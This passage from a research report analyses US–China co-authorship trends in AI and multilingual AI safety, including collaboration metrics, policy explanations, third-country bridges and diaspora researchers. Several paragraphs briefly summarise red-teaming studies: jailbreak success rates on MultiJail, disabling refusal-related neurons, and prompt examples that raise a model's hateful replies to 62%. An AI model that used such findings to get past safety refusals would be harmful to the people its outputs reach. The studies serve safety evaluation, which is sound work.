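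The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses a single figure for both countries in ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. Let $C_{AB}$ be the number of joint papers between countries $A$ and $B$, with less weight on papers that also have authors elsewhere, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the two countries' total outputs. The collaboration intensity is:

$$I_{AB} = \frac{C_{AB}}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

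An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Between two years, China's output triples, American output grows by a fifth, and the number of joint papers rises by 44%. For simplicity, every joint paper counts as one. The number of joint papers expected by chance is the product of the two countries' outputs divided by the total number of papers, a much simpler model than the one Gallo and colleagues used.

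| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a Chinese author | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Papers with an American author | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| All AI papers | 40,000 | 75,000 |
| Joint US–China papers | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 25% | 30% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 25% | 12% |
| Joint papers as a share of all papers | 6.3% | 4.8% |
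| Collaboration intensity | 25% | 19% |
| Joint papers expected by chance | 2,500 | 4,800 |
| Actual joint papers as a share of those expected | 100% | 75% |

A journalist could use these numbers to report that cooperation is growing, that American researchers depend more on China, or that the two countries are drifting apart. The Wire China doesn't say what total Zhang's declining share is measured against, although in this example whether the share falls depends on which total is used.

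Using fractional counting, Hung found that China's share of AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the EU fell from over 57% to less than 25%. When China's output grows this fast, joint US–China papers have to increase very quickly to keep their share of it.

ASPI found that the weighted volume of US–China papers has fallen since 2019, so growth in total output doesn't fully explain the decline in their share. Its data cover 74 technologies, including AI, and the trend in AI alone may differ. The weighting could also exaggerate the fall if joint papers increasingly include authors from third countries.

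Two sources together suggest that American researchers were on about 13% of China's papers in the late 2010s and a little over 5% in recent years. According to ASPI, nearly half of China's international collaborations in these technologies involved American researchers in 2016, and slightly more than a quarter do now. Times Higher Education reports that 27.4% of China's papers in all sciences had foreign co-authors in 2018, and 20% in 2023. The estimates come from multiplying these shares, which cover different sets of papers, so only the direction and rough size of the fall are reliable.

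### Conferences, teams and Europe

Most work on language models appears at conferences, but Web of Science, which Zhang and ASPI both used, covers journals better than conferences. Li and colleagues studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, in five subfields that include natural language processing (NLP). In the last five years of that period, the United States took part in about 34.6% of international collaborations and China in 29.8%, while collaborations between the two made up 12.4%. If all three percentages have the same base, the United States was the partner in about 42% of China's international collaborations at these conferences, well above the quarter that ASPI reports for technology research in general.

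Li and colleagues found that the percentage of papers with authors in more than one country rose in most subfields. In NLP, it rose from 11.2% in the early 2000s to 30.8% in 2020–2024. But the percentage of co-author pairs who work in different countries peaked in 2010–2014 in most subfields and has fallen since.

Larger teams could explain some of the difference. A paper by three people in China and two in the United States has ten pairs of authors, six of them international. With five more authors in China, only 16 of the paper's 45 pairs would be international, though it would be equally international by the first measure.

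In machine learning, one of the five subfields, the percentage of international pairs dropped to 5% in 2020–2024. Li and colleagues suspect that worsening US–China relations caused the drop. However, their measure of machine learning collaboration with companies also fell sharply in those years, to 11.4%. Both measures rely on affiliations, so missing data could have caused both drops.

Citations measure something different from co-authorship, since a lab can build on foreign work without contacting its authors. They also affect which papers a study counts as important. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, based on about five million AI papers, reports that the two countries' joint work has more impact than their separate work. A sample limited to influential papers would therefore probably contain a higher share of joint papers than a sample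 of all papers.

The US–China figures leave out the rest of the West. MERICS identified nearly 37,000 joint European-Chinese AI papers in English from 2017 to 2022, or about 6,000 a year. That is too many to ignore, although they can't simply be added to the US–China total.

### Explanations for the decline

American policy is the most common explanation. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage, ran from 2018 to 2022 and prosecuted academics for not disclosing ties to Chinese institutions. The US government has since narrowed its science agreement with China. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) cites a *Science* report from this year on lawmakers who proposed banning all joint research with China. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes universities in both countries as struggling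 to keep up contacts without falling under suspicion.

Researchers describe similar effects. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries and that people worry even about giving talks at Chinese universities. Thousands of joint papers still appear each year, so his first remark can't be true of AI as a whole, but it may well describe his own circle. A professor at an American public university said it was now very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Fewer such students would mean fewer of the personal ties that Stanford HAI gave as one reason for the earlier growth.

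Chinese institutions have also discouraged cooperation. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published rules that appeared to bar institutions under US sanctions, including Huawei and SenseTime. The organisers withdrew the rules four days later and apologised, saying they had meant to apply a much narrower list. By then the China Association for Science and Technology had cut funding for researchers to attend, and even after the withdrawal it refused to credit papers from the 2026 conference when assessing scientists. Some researchers in China decided not to submit. A boycott makes joint papers harder to plan, even when nobody objects to the partnership itself, because co-authors need a venue that suits them all.

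Reduced funding is another possible cause. ASPI reports that the Australian Research Council's funding for projects with partners in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Support from UK Research and Innovation for joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022.

This evidence does not prove that policy caused the decline. The American peak in 2019 coincided with the early years of the China Initiative, but the pandemic began soon afterwards and interrupted visits and student exchanges. Comparing countries is more informative than the date. ASPI found that China's collaboration intensity fell with the United States, levelled off with the United Kingdom from 2021, and rose with Italy, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. A larger Chinese output lowers collaboration intensity with every partner, so if China's growth were the only cause, the figure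 should have fallen for most of them. The pattern fits a policy effect, although some of the countries where collaboration rose started from very low levels.

There is less evidence for a new break in 2022. Neither Gallo and colleagues' work on AI nor *The AI research space* covers the years after 2021, and Li and colleagues treat 2020 to 2024 as a single period. The China Initiative ended just as Zhang's fourth phase began, so any further decline could reflect its lasting effects, later measures or something else.

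### Do these rates apply to multilingual safety?

NLP is the closest subfield to multilingual AI safety with an available rate of international co-authorship, and about 30.8% of its conference papers are international. US–China links make up about 8% of international links in machine learning and 15% in web and information retrieval research, the highest of the five subfields. NLP probably falls between the two, which would make roughly 2.5% to 4.6% of all NLP papers US–China collaborations. This estimate is likely to be a little low, because a paper with authors in three countries contains three links. It also leaves out Chinese papers with European, Canadian or Australian partners.

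One of the ten papers in the title-page count was a joint American-Chinese paper. If the true share were 3.8%, a random sample of ten would contain at least one such paper about a third of the time. The count therefore gives no reason to think that multilingual safety differs from NLP in general, but it is also far too small to show that the two are alike.

There are plausible reasons for a difference in either direction:

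| Reason | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual work needs speakers of several languages | More joint papers | Some, for international teams in general |
| Public datasets make projects easier to share | More joint papers | None on co-authorship |
| Chinese researchers trained in the West keep their contacts | More joint papers | Stanford HAI suggests this for AI, without figures |
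| Safety research can involve sensitive information | Fewer joint papers | Argument only, from Bucknall and colleagues |
| Governments fund less research with China | Fewer joint papers | Funding figures from ASPI, not specific to AI |
| Chinese safety tests follow Chinese rules | Fewer joint papers | Individual examples, such as *CHILLGuard* |

The best evidence for the language argument comes from two large projects that Li and colleagues mention. ROOTS, a multilingual text collection, has 54 authors at universities and companies in several countries, and GEMv2, a benchmark for generating text in many languages, has 77. But neither is a safety project, and Li and colleagues also suggest that adapting work to several languages makes cooperation across borders harder. LinguaSafe's all-mainland team also shows that researchers can have the language skills they need without a foreign partner.

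Public test sets such as MultiJail and XSafety make joint projects easier, but they can also discourage co-authorship, because researchers have less need for a partner to supply the data.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation on safety could improve a rival's AI systems or reveal information relevant to national security. This concern applies more to some topics than others. Tests of whether a model will help build a biological weapon raise it in any language, but a study of toxic comments in Hausa or Thai mostly doesn't. Political caution could therefore reduce joint work on jailbreaks while having little effect on joint work on toxicity. Detecting this would require counting joint papers by topic.

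## Singapore, the Gulf and Chinese researchers abroad

Researchers in China and the West who don't write papers together may still be connected through colleagues in a third country or Chinese researchers who have moved abroad. A count of joint papers misses these connections. Singapore and the Gulf states are the most important third countries, since several multilingual safety papers come from there.

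### Singapore's highly cited papers

Singapore has 165 highly cited AI safety articles, which puts it seventh in ETO's ranking. It is outside the top ten for total articles in 2019–2024, so its total can't exceed the 931 of tenth-placed Japan. At least 17.7% of Singapore's articles are therefore highly cited, compared with about 14% for both the United States and China.

Nanyang Technological University has an author on 75 of the 165 highly cited safety articles. It is not among the ten institutions with the most safety articles, and the tenth has 326, so at least 23% of Nanyang's safety articles are highly cited.

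None of this shows that Singapore connects China with the West. The 165 articles could all come from teams within Singapore, or all have American co-authors and no Chinese ones. Australia, which this classification places in the West, has an even higher rate, 19.4%. Whole counting may also inflate the figures for small countries, since a single author in Singapore gives the country full credit for a much-cited Stanford paper.

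Gallo and colleagues found that, in AI research generally, Singapore moved closer to China and away from the United States. Singapore was therefore changing partners more than bringing the two sides together.

### Four papers, four patterns

Four multilingual safety papers show how much the role of third countries can vary. They are examples rather than a representative sample, so their proportions can't be generalized to the field.

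*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training models to favour safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as they do in English. On the MultiJail test set, the method cut the average success rate of attacks on one Llama model from 32% to 6%. Six of the paper's eleven authors are at Harbin Institute of Technology in north-east China, and four are at three universities in Singapore. The paper counts as co-authorship between China and the West only because the eleventh, Tongtong Wu, is at Monash University in Australia.

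In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a set of neurons, under 0.3% of the total, that affects refusals both in English and in other languages. Switching off these neurons raised the success rate of MultiJail attacks on a Qwen model from 22% to 34% in languages other than English, while switching off random neurons barely changed it. Six authors are at three mainland Chinese universities and three are at the National University of Singapore. The paper counts as third-country because it has no Western institution.

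*MPO* and *Who Transfers Safety?* share two authors, Weixiang Zhao of Harbin and Tat-Seng Chua of the National University of Singapore, so they are evidence of a single continuing partnership. The contact author is in Harbin for *MPO* and in Singapore for *Who Transfers Safety?*, which suggests that either side can lead.

The other two papers involve Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, and neither lists a mainland Chinese university. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 8,169 questions in Kazakh and Russian. Thirteen of its fourteen authors are at MBZUAI, and the fourteenth is at Monash. Two of the thirteen also list the University of Copenhagen or the University of Melbourne.

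*Qorǵau* is linked to Chinese-language research because much of it adapts a Chinese safety dataset. A native Chinese speaker translated 3,042 questions into English, and others translated them into Kazakh and Russian, replacing references to Chinese dynasties with ones to Kazakh history.

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SGToxicGuard, a test of hateful output in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Adding two hateful example dialogues to the prompt raised one regional model's rate of hateful replies in Chinese from about 1% to 62%. Three of the authors are at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), and the fourth, Preslav Nakov, who also co-wrote *Qorǵau*, is at MBZUAI.

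| Paper | Authors in mainland China | Authors in Singapore | Authors at MBZUAI | Authors with a Western affiliation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (*MPO*) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Joint |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Who Transfers Safety?*) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Third-country |
| Goloburda and colleagues (*Qorǵau*) | 0 | 0 | 13 | 3 | Third-country |
| Hu and colleagues (SGToxicGuard) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Third-country |

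If Singapore counted as Western, *Who Transfers Safety?* would also count as a joint Chinese-Western paper. It would be a good example of Chinese researchers working with people abroad, but a poor one of cooperation with the West.

Some work in these places has no foreign partner. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce less toxic Singlish. All six authors are at SUTD or GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Singapore's four official languages and its creole are reason enough for researchers there to study multilingual safety, even if they have no wish to mediate between larger countries.

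The Gulf also has branch campuses that are hard to classify. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of 5,717 Kazakh prompts written in the style of children and teenagers, comes entirely from Northwestern University in Qatar. The paper is third-country if classified by location but Western-only if classified by headquarters. Microsoft's Beijing lab poses the same problem in reverse. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* is also the second Kazakh safety dataset covered here that comes from the Gulf.

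The Gulf produces much less AI research overall than Singapore. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Singapore had 157 lead authors, the United Arab Emirates 28 and Saudi Arabia 10, according to The Economist. The conference accepted 5,823 papers.

### What would make a country a bridge

The standard measure for this is betweenness centrality. Suppose a lab in Harbin and one in Boston have never published together, but both have published with the same lab in Singapore. The shortest route between them in the co-authorship network then runs through Singapore. A node's betweenness is the number of pairs of other nodes whose shortest route passes through it, with a fraction counted where several routes are equally short:

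$$B(v) = \sum_{\substack{s<t\\ s,t\neq v}} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes between nodes $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$.

The four papers happen to give a network of five countries: China, Singapore, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Denmark. (This leaves out LibrAI, an organisation on the title page of *Qorǵau* that gives no location.) Seven of the ten possible pairs share a paper. The calculation only concerns the three that don't:

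- **China and the Emirates:** there are two shortest routes, one through Singapore and one through Australia, so each gets half a point.
- **China and Denmark:** the only shortest route runs through Australia, which gets a full point.
- **Singapore and Denmark:** the routes run through Australia and the Emirates, which get half a point each.

Australia scores highest as a bridge, with 2 points out of a possible 6, while Singapore scores only half a point. But Australia's links with China and Singapore depend entirely on Wu, *MPO*'s only Monash author. Without Wu, China would be linked to the other countries only through Singapore, and Singapore to Australia and Denmark only through the Emirates.

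| Country | Betweenness, all four papers | Betweenness without the Monash author of *MPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2 | 0 |
| Singapore | 0.5 | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.5 | 4 |
| China | 0 | 0 |
| Denmark | 0 | 0 |

Removing one author multiplies Singapore's betweenness score by six, although Singapore's researchers have done nothing different. Betweenness measures how much other nodes in a network depend on a given node to connect them, so it can rise just because direct links disappear. If Chinese and Western researchers stopped working together, third countries would look more important as bridges even if they published no more than before.

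The measure also depends on whether the nodes are people or institutions. The two papers with MBZUAI authors share no author with the other two, so a network of people has no route from Harbin to Abu Dhabi. A network of institutions has two, through SUTD and through Monash, because different people at the same university count as one node.

In a network of countries covering all AI research, Singapore can't be a bridge between China and the United States, because the two countries are linked directly. Weighting the links by the number of joint papers doesn't change this. A common method sets the length of a link to one divided by the number of joint papers, so that frequent partners are close together. The United States and China share more papers than any other pair of countries, so their link is the shortest in the network, and any detour has at least two longer links.

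A useful test of Singapore's role in multilingual safety would therefore map a co-authorship network of individual authors, using only papers from that field. It should also report how many people in Singapore have published with both mainland Chinese and Western colleagues, and how many papers have co-authors from Singapore, mainland China and the West. Gallo and colleagues' results can't show this because they compare pairs of countries, not the routes between them.

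### Where Chinese-trained researchers work

Researchers who were born or first trained in China but work elsewhere are another possible connection between China and the West. Title pages don't identify them, so studies of AI talent usually look up where authors earned their first degree.

The latest source is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 as a successor to MacroPolo's tracker. It covers over 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors, about 40% of the total. Of those with a first degree from China, 69% now work there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives figures from MacroPolo's 2019 sample, in which the share was 37%. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the 2022 figure for authors at American institutions, and the Carnegie Endowment reports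 a rise of four points since then.

| NeurIPS conference | Authors with a Chinese first degree | Share of these working in China | Share of authors at US institutions with a Chinese first degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 27% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 38% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | About 42% |

The last two columns show that Chinese-trained researchers increasingly stay in China but also make up more of the American workforce, because there are so many more of them. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of conference authors who trained and work in China, which rose from about 11% in 2019 to 39% in 2025. The share who trained in China and work abroad stayed between about 18% and 20% throughout, even as the field grew. Nearly all the increase in the Chinese-trained share has therefore been inside China.

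The exact numbers depend on the sample. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers from the same conference and found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, rather than 42%. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, the same analysis found that half of all the researchers began their careers in China, compared with 57% in the Carnegie study. The two studies have similar figures for the share who stay in China, at 68% and 69%.

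NeurIPS is also an imperfect guide to multilingual safety research, much of which appears at language technology conferences. The Economist notes that Chinese universities may reward conference papers more, while leading American researchers increasingly work in labs that publish little. Both factors would make China's share of talent look larger than it is.

Most Chinese researchers who work in the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

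Researchers who return to China can bring contacts, but a paper they later write in Beijing counts as Chinese-only unless those contacts co-author it. The Hoover Institution (2026) looked at the past affiliations of 356 researchers named on seven papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Over half had never listed an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China, and the length of their stay was a poor predictor of whether they returned.

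This finding and the figure of 87 in 100 can both be true because the two studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang sampled people who were working in the United States in 2019, while the Hoover study sampled people who later wrote papers for a company in China, so it was bound to find many who had returned. Neither study gives the return rate for all Chinese researchers who trained abroad.

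### Guessing origin from names

Looking up the education of thousands of authors is slow, so it is tempting to let a program guess their origin from their names. Such a program starts with a list of people whose background is known, and learns how often each surname, given name or sequence of letters occurs in each group. It then estimates the probability that someone with a given name belongs to a particular group:

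$$P(\text{group} \mid \text{name}) = \frac{P(\text{name} \mid \text{group}) \, P(\text{group})}{P(\text{name})}$$

The term $P(\text{group})$ is the group's share of the population being studied. The surname Lee can be Chinese, Korean or English, and which is most likely depends on whether the person is in Singapore, Seoul or Leeds. A program's error rate on American voters therefore doesn't apply to people who write AI papers.

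A program that identifies Chinese names can miss some of them and wrongly flag other names. Even with neither error, it would be a poor measure of how many researchers come from China, because it would also count Chinese Americans and Singaporeans with Chinese names. In an invented group of 1,000 authors at American universities, 300 are Chinese nationals who took their first degree in China, 60 are Chinese Americans or Singaporeans with Chinese names, and 640 have names of other origins. A program that recognises 95% of Chinese names and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would pick out 285 of the Chinese nationals, 57 of the Chinese Americans and Singaporeans, and about 13 of the others.

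The program flagged 355 people, 80% of whom are Chinese nationals. A program that classified every name correctly would flag all 360 people with Chinese names, 83% of whom are Chinese nationals. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from 60 people whose names the program classified correctly but who are not Chinese nationals, because a name can indicate ancestry but not citizenship or schooling.

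Spelling can also help distinguish mainland Chinese researchers from Singaporeans, because mainland China writes names in pinyin, its official romanisation, while many families in Singapore use spellings based on southern Chinese languages. The surname Chen in pinyin is often Tan in Singapore, Lin is often Lim, and Cai is often Chua. But some Singaporeans use pinyin, and so do many Chinese Americans whose parents left the mainland in recent decades. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnically Chinese, so a program that only checks whether a name is Chinese would mark most local researchers as part of China's diaspora.

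The country of a researcher's first degree is a better proxy. It classifies a Californian with Chinese grandparents and a Berkeley degree as American, which is right for a study of the diaspora. But it also misclassifies a Chinese citizen who went to MIT at eighteen as American, and a Singaporean who studied at Tsinghua as Chinese.

Shared names can also distort co-authorship networks. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in pinyin without tone marks, so a database may merge a Wei Wang in Beijing with a Wei Wang in Los Angeles. The merged author appears to have co-authors in both countries and may get a high betweenness score, even though neither person has written with anyone in the other country. In a field of a few hundred papers, checking affiliations and email addresses by hand would catch most of these errors.

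### International or domestic?

When Chinese-trained researchers at an American university test Chinese jailbreaks, their paper is Western-only by affiliation, but some people would see it as cooperation between China and the United States.

Chinese researchers abroad may owe their language skills and early training to China, and former classmates there can be a source of advice, data and future students. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the two research communities as deeply intertwined, partly because people move between them. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) likewise reports that American industry relies on Chinese engineers and that researchers in the two countries continue to cooperate.

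On the other hand, an American university employs the authors, and American rules govern their work. Possibly nobody in China knew about the project. Many diaspora researchers have spent most of their careers abroad, and judging by the 87 who stayed, this seems usual among those who find work in the United States. Treating their papers as foreign collaboration also harms the researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

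Counting every American paper that has an author with a Chinese first degree as cooperation with China would also turn a large part of American AI research into joint work. If 35% to 42% of authors at American institutions have such a degree, and teams formed at random, 82% to 89% of four-person American teams would include at least one. Real teams don't form at random, so the true figure is probably lower, but the count would still be a poor measure of whether people in the two countries work together.

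For a count of joint papers, it is therefore better to treat diaspora papers as domestic work. Publication records can partly answer the separate question of whether diaspora researchers help to create joint papers. For each US-based author of a multilingual safety paper, a researcher could check where the author took their first degree and whether they had published with a mainland Chinese institution in the previous five years. If authors with Chinese degrees had published with mainland institutions much more often than colleagues in the same departments, that would be evidence that diaspora researchers help to create joint papers.
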